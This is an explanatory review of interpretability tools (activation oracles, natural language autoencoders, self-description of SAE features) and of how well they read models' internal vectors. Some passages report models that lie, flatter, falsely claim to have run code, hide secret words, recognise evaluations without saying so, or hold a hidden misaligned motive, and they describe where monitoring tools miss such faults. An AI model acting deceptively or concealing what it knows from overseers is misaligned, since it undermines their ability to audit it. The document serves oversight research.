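Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, so wrong answers sound as confident as right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to estimate confidence on the secret-word task, with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method. One was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another, forced choice, was to calculate the probability of each of the 20 possible words and choose the most likely. The AUC columns show how well each measure of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

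| Oracle's model | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether their answers are correct. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

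The forced-choice results show that the oracles extract more than appears in their free answers. Most wrong free answers were words like "secret" or "password", which fit the question without answering it. In a third to a half of those cases, the right word was still the most probable of the 20 options. But an auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't have a list of possible answers.

Without such a list, the best option was to ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence:

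$$c = \frac{\text{number of samples with the most common answer}}{20}.$$

At the default level of randomness, this confidence differed from the true success rate by about 6 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 56 to 78 for stated confidence. Bauer and colleagues had used the same idea as a filter. Their oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time, but when they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right. The filter kept 19.4% of the cases, so it discarded more than half of the right answers.

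Checking whether samples agree won't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time. For example, an oracle that answers "10" for every sum may well do so in all 20 samples. Asking the same question about vectors from unrelated prompts would expose that kind of error.

Accuracy also depends on which layer the vectors come from. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, the Qwen3.6 oracle named 41% of the words from vectors taken three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% from vectors taken in the middle. An auditor who tried only the middle layer could easily conclude there was nothing to find.

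### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle reads a model less well when it was trained on that model's own vectors. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B, each to hide one of five words, including "leaf" and "moon", and trained a separate oracle on vectors from each copy. The oracles differed only in which model supplied those vectors.

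For the models that had trained only on hinting, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret managed 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. When one subject model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. (The 94% isn't comparable with Karvonen and colleagues' 21%. Bersia and Gaintseva took vectors from the model's replies, and in some conditions those replies contained hints that could give the word away.)

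A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations at layer 33, and removing the fine-tuning from the oracle's layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again. So the oracle still represented the word but had learned not to report it.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues describe a related problem in a post from August 2026. They built oracles from models that already had the behaviour the oracle was supposed to detect. One small model had learned to fixate on Italian food and another on military submarines. The Italian-food oracle often missed Italian food but detected submarines about as well as an oracle built from a normal model, and the submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. Twenty oracles built from Taboo models were also worse at finding their own secret words.

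Their proposed explanation adds a trace of the fixation, $q(x)$, to the split of a vector into the model's average $\mu$ and a part $\delta(x)$ that is specific to the prompt $x$:

$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + \delta(x).$$

The correct answers in training concern the prompt's content, so they depend on $\delta(x)$. Since $q(x)$ appears in every training example and no correct answer mentions it, the oracle learns to ignore it, just as it ignores $\mu$. This explanation is the researchers' intuition, not a proven mechanism, but it also fits Bersia and Gaintseva's results.

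Most published tests avoid the problem because they start with a normal model, build the oracle from it and then add the secret. A company that wants to check its own model for a fault that arose during pretraining may have no earlier version without the fault. If an oracle built from the faulty model reports no fault, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

### How well do oracles work now?

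Two studies from November 2026 tested oracles on problems closer to real oversight. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used five tests of whether Qwen3.6 27B had, for example, flattered a user, lied under pressure or falsely claimed to have run code. An oracle averaged an AUC of 0.796, slightly better than asking the model directly (0.776) but worse than a different model that only read the transcript (0.828). Some of the tests were small, with 40 cases for cheating on coding tasks, so the ranking of the three methods could change.

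*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's activations reveal that it recognises a test when it doesn't say so. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The oracle had to predict whether the sign would appear, using a vector taken before the answer. Its median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.632 with the best of 18 ways of asking, which was selected using those same prompts. The best linear probe reached 0.661 and the best version of the Jacobian lens 0.717. The researchers consider none of the three methods reliable.

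Running the oracle's prompt with the fine-tuning switched off amounts to untrained injection into the original model. This gave a median AUC of 0.362 with the same way of asking and 0.580 with the way that worked best for it. An AUC well below 0.5, like the first figure, means that the answers contain information but with the labels reversed. If we reverse the model's answers on all four sets, the median becomes 0.638, about the same as the oracle's. A user wouldn't know to reverse them, so the training was useful, but it may mainly have taught the model which answer to give instead of helping it find more in the vector.

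### Is the model still reading itself?

An oracle has the same weights as the subject model apart from small LoRA additions, but the answers it trains on come from outside the model. A GPT model wrote the answers about instructions, so the oracle learns to answer those questions as GPT would. The oracle's blind spots show that training also determines what it leaves out.

The reader doesn't need to share weights with the model it reads, either. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about activations from an image generator. Using activations from a half-finished image, it could answer questions about details that were still hard for a person to see. The language model had not previously been trained on the image generator's internal format, so a model's success at reading its own vectors after training isn't evidence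 that it has special access to itself.

A fine-tuned reader is better understood as a tool made from the model than as the model describing itself. It resembles a very large probe that takes questions in words, and researchers have to test it on vectors whose contents they know.

Using the same model could still matter if the reader is given the original text, because a copy of the subject model computes the same activations as it reads, at every layer and position. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses this by training the model to answer questions about its own conversations, without injection. The model reached an average AUC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to predict its own behaviour.

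Bauer and colleagues tried a similar comparison early in their project. They trained a copy of the model on the same questions as their oracle but gave it the text instead of the vectors, and it performed about as well. They aren't confident enough in this run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would add little for monitoring a model whose transcript is available. Oracles could still show which position or layer holds a piece of information, and they could extract hidden information from a fine-tuned model that doesn't appear in any text.

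## Can a description be checked by rebuilding the vector from it?

Most of the tests so far relied on an answer the researchers already knew, such as a secret word or a topic. Researchers have no such answer for a vector from ordinary use, but they can turn its description back into a vector and measure how close the result is to the original.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method built on this idea, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two fine-tuned copies of the subject model. One copy, the reader, receives a vector and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA can be trained on vectors whose contents nobody knows, because the only target it needs is the original vector. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely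 related method.

### How the two copies learn

The reader receives each vector, scaled to a large fixed length, in place of a token embedding. It is prompted to write four or five short snippets about the vector. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the vector came from. After it processes the description, a learned matrix and offset convert its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

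An untrained copy writes nonsense when given such a vector, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and saved the vector at the last token. They had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The reader learns to write the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the summary. Opus saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about what the vector contains.

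The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better ones more probable. Each step works like this:

1. Take a batch of vectors from ordinary text.
2. Have the reader write several descriptions of each vector $h$.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description $z$ into a vector $\hat h(z)$.
4. Give each description a reward, which in its basic form is $r = -\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$.
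5. Adjust the reader to make descriptions with above-average rewards more probable, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error.

If three descriptions of a vector lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more probable and the third less.

Nothing in this reward requires readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore also penalise the reader for moving too far from its behaviour after the warm start. The penalty is

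$$\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid h)}{p_0(z \mid h)}\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reader now gives a description, $p_0$ is the probability it gave the same description after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the strength. A description that has become 100 times as probable adds $4.6\beta$. Gibberish that the reader would almost never have written after the warm start is therefore expensive.

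The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. The denominator is the variance, which is also the error we would get by guessing the average vector every time. If the error is 0.3 and the variance is 1.0, the FVE is $1 - 0.3/1.0 = 0.7$. With the same error and a variance of 0.5, it would be only 0.4.

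The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions also became more useful for answering questions with known answers, though the gains were sometimes small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and the reader writes about 500 tokens for every vector.

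### A code between the two copies

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description has enough information to identify the vector, not that the description is true. For example, if the reader wrote about bananas whenever a vector concerned contract law, the reconstructor could learn to turn those descriptions back into contract-law vectors. The reconstruction would be accurate even though the description was useless.

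Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï got a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. A typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% of the way towards the one rebuilt from another conversation's description. But about 5% of paraphrases moved it more than 25% of the way, and nothing in their wording showed which ones would.

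These tests are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but they wouldn't detect the banana code, because a French translation would still be about bananas. A better test for that kind of code is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that didn't train with the reader. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with small NLAs and template-based texts whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the two copies developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. With an independent reconstructor, the reconstruction depended on this wording in 8 to 23% of cases, down from 53 to 89%, and still depended on the true claims.

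Dingeto's result shows that ordinary training can produce such codes, but not that large NLAs have them. Denamganaï describes a relevant test by Audrey Anurin, who gave descriptions from one open model's reader to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to about 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the information must therefore be in a form that other models can use. The loss could come from a private code or from differences between the models.

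Anurin concludes that these NLAs mostly summarise the preceding text. That would explain why their descriptions transfer, but it also means good reconstruction isn't evidence that the reader found anything beyond the text.

### Right theme, wrong details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions are true by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split them into claims and compare each claim with the source text. For a passage on Korean history, the Opus 4.6 reader gave the theme correctly but also named a historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Overall, claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the text.

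Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. This repetition is useful because it can be checked without knowing the right answer, although neighbouring vectors have much in common and could lead the reader to the same mistake. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, advises reading descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims.

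The reconstructor might help identify false claims, because deleting a false claim should do little harm to the rebuilt vector. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual descriptions were too noisy to be much help.

Denamganaï made a more direct comparison by having a model change one claim in a description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The vector rebuilt from the unaltered description was closer to the original vector than those rebuilt from descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than those rebuilt from the altered descriptions only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47 to 73%), where chance is 50%.

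The geometry explains why one false claim costs so little. The rebuilt vector typically misses the original by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error $\theta$ is then given by

$$\cos\theta \approx \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ \approx 0.9268,$$

so $\theta$ is about 22.06 degrees. The false claim adds only 0.06 degrees, which is also what Denamganaï measured. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim adds 1.78 degrees on average, so a faithful paraphrase can easily score worse than the original wording with a false claim in it.

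The 60.2% figure may be too pessimistic because Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. If many of their claims were false, the edit often replaced one false claim with another, leaving no correct choice. If only half the original claims were true, for instance, the reconstructor would need to recognise about 70% of the true ones to get the same overall result.

Dingeto reversed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from another NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. Only about 2% of the changes clearly affected reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time. But linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic. The vectors may contain few of the details that the reader is expected to describe, in which case the reader would have to make them up.

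### Training on false summaries

The warm start uses guesses, so in summer 2026 Zhang and Turner tested whether later training corrects bad ones. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B on different kinds of summaries, as Denamganaï also reports. One NLA started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Both used 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's version.

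Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text or the world. If a passage is about greyhounds, for example, the claim that it is about dogs is plausible. Plausibility doesn't show whether a claim correctly describes the model's processing, which nobody could check. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the claims in descriptions of vectors from 1,000 new texts.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
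|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt vectors almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the badly initialised NLA, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such decline, perhaps because they used larger models, more data and a different judge.

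The false summaries were partly true, which may explain part of the result. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it had to invent everything else, and the last token matters a great deal for rebuilding the vector. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn what they stood for, which would be another form of the banana code.

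Training did remove content that didn't help reconstruction. In another experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The reader stopped writing it within 100 training steps, probably because a sentence that is the same for every vector takes up space without helping to identify any of them. A false claim that varies with the vector can help reconstruction, so training is less likely to remove it.

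After a reader of the study asked about a more mechanical warm start, one of the researchers warm-started an NLA by training it to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.67, the same as a newly trained ordinary NLA. Its output looked like invented passages, often with the right subject and the wrong details. Very different kinds of writing can apparently reach the same FVE.

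Zhang and Turner note that they studied one small, fairly old model. They also report that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA was more accurate. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes, 28% of those naming entities and 24% of those about details were judged true. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of their own much less accurate NLAs. The two teams judged claims differently, but the comparison is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

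### Editing a description to change the model

A more informative use of the reconstructor is to test whether a description corresponds to something that affects behaviour. The couplet experiment did this, and its edited description changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme from "rabbit" about half the time. Besides replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If $\Delta$ is the vector rebuilt from the edited description minus the one rebuilt from the original, the change to the model's own vector was

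$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole vector with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures on Opus.

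The experiment supports the claim about the rhyme, but not the rest of the description, which included an invented line about wearing a white jacket. The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. Applying the same vector to a couplet unrelated to rabbits would help distinguish these explanations.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus had to name a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually chose an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit didn't contain any of the numbers the model then produced. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

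Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the description captured what Opus believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited vector might work like an added instruction, so the experiment shows a causal connection but not that the state was a belief.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to the findings on whether Claude recognises safety tests. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being evaluated on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised it. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts could respond in the same way. The findings are still much stronger evidence than a good FVE would be, because they come from changing the model's situation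 and checking a prediction.

### Secrets and missing causes

NLAs can sometimes reveal information that isn't in the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's vectors from those of models trained to hide a secret word. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results on models left out of that training.

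In Anthropic's auditing test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned Claude model without access to the training data that caused it. The agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. But the NLA's reader began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had learned about the motive too. This doesn't matter much if the goal is to expose the motive, but it makes it harder to know whether the information came from the vector or from the reader's own training.

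An NLA may also leave out the information an auditor needs most. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, pressured two open models to choose particular answers to survey questions. A simple classifier could identify the model's answer from the NLA descriptions with an AUC of at least 0.98, but its AUC was at most 0.60 when it had to determine whether the pressure had changed the answer. In one case, a linear probe on the same vectors reached an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions, so the vectors held information that the descriptions didn't convey.

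Sood then added a sentence to the descriptions saying whether the pressure had worked. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with its opposite. If the reconstructor can't use this information, the reader gets no reward for including it, and a different prompt may not help.

Dingeto proposes fixing this by training the subject model as well, so that simple probes can read chosen content from its vectors. Researchers can then check claims about that content without relying on reconstruction. On Pythia 160M, a small model, an independent probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The AUC was still 0.95 when an adversary edited false descriptions to maximize their reconstruction score. But researchers must choose the content in advance, so the method can't check claims about anything they didn't choose.

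## Do models label their own vectors better than a separate model does?

An SAE feature has two sides. For an activation vector $h$, the SAE computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, determines when each feature fires. The second equation, the decoder, contains the features' directions. Auto-interp describes passages in which a feature fires, so its descriptions depend on the encoder. In self-description, the reader receives only the feature's decoder direction.

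A separate model that labels a feature from a handful of passages can mistake a coincidence in them for the feature's meaning, and it has no information about what the feature does to the output. Meng and colleagues cite studies in which auto-interp labels were too broad or failed to distinguish a feature from others. A model describing its own vectors has no access to the encoder's threshold, so the direction for "compile" could look the same whether the feature fires only on that word or also on "build" and "assemble". It also tends to give a word's meaning instead of the word, as it did for the "Char" feature.

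*From Input to Output* (2026) argues that a label based only on what activates a feature, or only on how the feature changes the output, is incomplete, and that merging both kinds of evidence into one label isn't enough. Its method, DAFI, uses an AI agent that develops hypotheses about both a feature's activation and its effect, and reuses what it learns on later features.

### What the two routes need

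*Group-SAE* (2024) used a typical auto-interp method. It recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, it showed Gemini 2.0 Flash ten passages that activated the feature and ten random ones, and had the model write a label and then score it. Each new SAE requires another run over the text.

Untrained self-description avoids this, but it needs many attempts per feature because the right scale varies. The 32 attempts that Kharlapenko and colleagues made still take little compute when the subject model is small.

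Trained self-description depends on auto-interp. Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B in about 10 GPU-hours, but they used 61,521 features that already had auto-interp labels. Meng and colleagues used 12,000 to 48,000 labels for each SAE, after filtering out unreliable ones. The method saves work later, when the trained reader describes features that nobody has labelled.

### The first comparison, on Gemma 2B

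In 2024, Kharlapenko and colleagues compared untrained self-description with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. They took half of the features from layer 6 of Gemma 2B, removed those with low self-similarity, and used Llama 70B to judge whether the descriptions agreed with the labels. The agreement rate was about 51% when the judge was given all 32 descriptions and 54% when it was given only the three that the composite metric ranked highest. The top three are among the 32, so the extra descriptions probably caused it to make errors.

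Measuring agreement doesn't show which description is right when the two differ, so the researchers picked 100 disagreements at random and judged them by hand, once leniently and once strictly. Under the lenient standard, they accepted a self-description that captured the concept even if it didn't name the exact word.

| Verdict | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-description is right | 33 | 20 |
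| Only the auto-interp label is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 30 | 29 |
| Both are right, but the correct self-description is not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-description did much better by the lenient standard, but the two routes did equally well by the strict one. Both descriptions were right in 35 to 39 of the supposed disagreements, so Llama 70B had often missed a match. Correcting for this raises the agreement between the two routes from 51% of features to about 70%.

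The hand judgements also look noisy. The strict standard was meant to be harder on self-descriptions, and the number of features they described correctly fell from 68 to 59. But the number of correct auto-interp labels rose from 44 to 60, even though the labels were the same. The researchers must have changed their minds about some features or labels between the two rounds, so the 33 to 9 result is weaker evidence than it seems.

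The baseline was also weak, because GPT-3.5 had written the Neuronpedia labels from only a few passages per feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully fair. They weren't confident that self-description should replace auto-interp, but they found that the two methods make different mistakes, which is a reason to read both sets of labels.

### Two ways to score a label

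Later studies replaced hand judgement with automatic tests. In detection scoring, a model reads the label and a mix of passages and decides which ones contain the feature. In a related test, fuzzing, the model decides whether the label fits the words marked in a passage. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the label is about American football positions, especially the tight end, so the model should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.

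The 98 to 100% scores for the event-handler feature come from generation scoring, which counts how many texts written to fit a label activate the feature.

The two tests reward different labels. Let $P$ be the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and $R$ the share of activating texts that fit the label. Generation scoring measures only $P$, whereas detection scoring often uses the F1 score, which combines the two:

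$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a feature fires on event handlers in any programming language, and 30% of the passages that activate it are in JavaScript. The label "event handlers in JavaScript" would get a perfect generation score, but its F1 would be only $2 \times 1 \times 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.46$. The label "computer code" would do badly on generation, since most code has no event handlers. But if the other passages in the detection test are random text, few of them contain code, so the label could have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95.

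Detection therefore favours auto-interp, whose labels summarise passages like those in the test. Pepper and colleagues consider generation scoring the natural test for self-description, because neither starts from passages. But generation scoring can't penalise a description that covers only a small part of what activates the feature. They also count a text as a success if the feature is active at all, so a feature that fires often will get some successes by chance. Scoring each feature with another feature's label would show how many successes to expect by chance.

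*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the auto-interp pipeline account for most of the variation in its scores, so we shouldn't compare scores from different studies directly.

### Llama's descriptions against the labels it learned from

Pepper and colleagues compared both routes on features held out from training. The features come from two public SAE collections, Llama Scope and one by the company Goodfire. The generation scores are percentages.

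| Description | Llama 8B, Llama Scope: generation | Llama 8B, Llama Scope: detection F1 | Llama 8B, Goodfire: generation | Llama 70B, Goodfire: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, scale and offset | 49.2 | 0.794 | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| Adapter with low-rank part | 47.8 | 0.814 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Label and five paraphrases | 44.7 | 0.816 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Label repeated six times | 41.9 | 0.821 | 59.0 | 54.8 |
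| Untrained injection | 31.3 | 0.684 | 40.4 | 49.1 |

On the 70B model, the adapter's descriptions clearly beat the labels. The adapter also produced at least one description with a nonzero score for 83.2% of features, compared with 79.8% for the paraphrased labels and 61.9% for untrained injection. On the 8B model, the result depended on the features and the test. In the generation test, the adapter beat the labels on Llama Scope's features and matched the paraphrased labels on Goodfire's. In the detection test, the original labels scored slightly higher.

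Every method had six attempts per feature, but six copies of a label are less varied than six descriptions generated at different scales. Paraphrasing the labels added variety but no information about the feature, and it raised their score on the 70B model by 8.6 percentage points. The adapter still leads by 8.0 points, and some of that lead may also come from variety, since a new scale can change a description's meaning as well as its wording. The adapter's score of 71.4% is therefore good evidence that it can find a better description than the label, but a single description shouldn't be expected to score that high.

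Pepper and colleagues point out that a larger subject model is also a more capable reader, which could explain why the adapter clearly beats the paraphrased labels on Goodfire's features at 70B but not at 8B. But the two models' features also come from different layers and have different labels. The repeated labels scored 4.2 points lower on the 70B model than on the 8B model, so the adapter may have been compared with weaker labels at 70B.

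The two adapters also rank differently on the two tests, and an overall winner would have to do well on both. The difference is clearer with an adapter trained on Goodfire's labels, which had the highest generation score on Llama Scope's features (50.1%) but a detection score of only 0.774.

### How a reader can beat its training labels

The auto-interp label for the event-handler feature was "The assistant should complete a code snippet". The same label appears on 51 features, and only 2% of texts written to fit it activated the event-handler feature. The adapter never trained on this feature, so it couldn't copy the bad label. It had learned from thousands of other features how directions relate to descriptions.

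Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy measurements. If we fit a straight line to 100 points that each have a typical error of 1, the line has a typical error of about $\sqrt{2/100} = 0.14$ at those points, because most of the errors cancel. Likewise, an error particular to one label has little effect on a rule learned from tens of thousands of labels.

Errors that all the labels share don't cancel out. If auto-interp always describes what activates a feature and never what the feature does, an adapter trained on its labels will probably learn to do the same.

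For only a few features, every version of the label scored 0 out of 10 and at least one self-description scored 10 out of 10. This happened for 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features on the 8B model and for 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope features. These counts leave out cases where the label was right and the adapter failed.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, gives another example, a feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label is about technical terms and algorithmic processes, but a fine-tuned model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that an automatic judge had scored zero for not matching the label. They attributed about 44% of the zeros to poor labels, 11% to errors by the judge, 18% to features that fire too rarely to characterise,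 and 28% to ordinary mistakes by the fine-tuned model. Agreement with auto-interp labels therefore understates how good the descriptions are.

### Training other models on the same vectors

In these comparisons, the model reading the vector has different evidence from the model labelling the passages. To find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, we have to give several models the same vectors and training, as Belinda Li and colleagues did in 2025. Their version of the privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. This claim is modest because it doesn't require the model to have any information that outsiders couldn't find out.

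The subject model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3.1 8B itself, to produce Neuronpedia labels from SAE features injected at the token embedding. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B also had to learn a projection, a matrix that converts the vectors into the format each model uses. The researchers tested the models on 1,550 new SAE features, full activation vectors from ordinary text, and differences between two activation vectors.

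A judge scored how well each description of a feature matched its label. For the other two tests, a simulator used the description to predict how strongly each token of a text would align with the vector. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, multiplied by 100.

| Model that writes the description | SAE features, match with label | Full activations, correlation | Differences, correlation |
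|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

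Llama explained its own features better than Qwen did, but by only 6 points. The gap was much larger for full activations, which none of the models had trained on. The larger Llama also did worse than the subject model on most tests, so general ability doesn't explain the results.

The subject model also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training data (1,024 features per layer), it reached 71% of its final score for matching the labels, whereas Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score.

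However, Llama 3 8B did just as well as the subject model, despite having different weights. With Gemma 2 9B as the subject, its chat version matched the labels better than Gemma itself (57.1 to 43.5), and Llama scored 34.5. A closely related model can therefore label the vectors as well as the subject model does, or better if it follows instructions better.

### Self-knowledge or a shared format?

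Belinda Li and colleagues found that models with activations more similar to the subject model's generally gave better explanations. On the same text, Llama 3 8B's activation vectors were 97% similar to the subject model's, and the chat version's were 85% similar. The similarity was 21% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection and 0.1% for Qwen.

Two models could hold the same information in unrelated coordinates, as the rotation argument from Elhage and colleagues shows, and comparing their vectors number by number would then show no similarity. Qwen's 0.1% therefore doesn't mean that it represents different concepts. In the 70B results, pre-training the projection to match the two models' activations improved the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which suggests that the difference in format accounts for much of the separate model's disadvantage.

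*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that any model that reads activation vectors has an advantage with its own, because they are already in its format, while another model would first need them translated. The advantage is real, but it comes from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

Belinda Li and colleagues also tested two tasks that a shared format explains less well. In the first, a model had to predict how replacing an activation would change the subject's output. Qwen predicted its own outputs exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama. But Qwen reached 59.9% when it didn't receive the activation, so most of its lead over Llama didn't depend on reading the activation.

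In the second task, the subject answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the model had to predict the answer without the hint. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly in 83.4% of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's correctly in 58.1%. This is a large advantage. But the prompt included the question, so Qwen could often have predicted correctly by answering it again, which would be useful self-prediction but not a report on an internal state.

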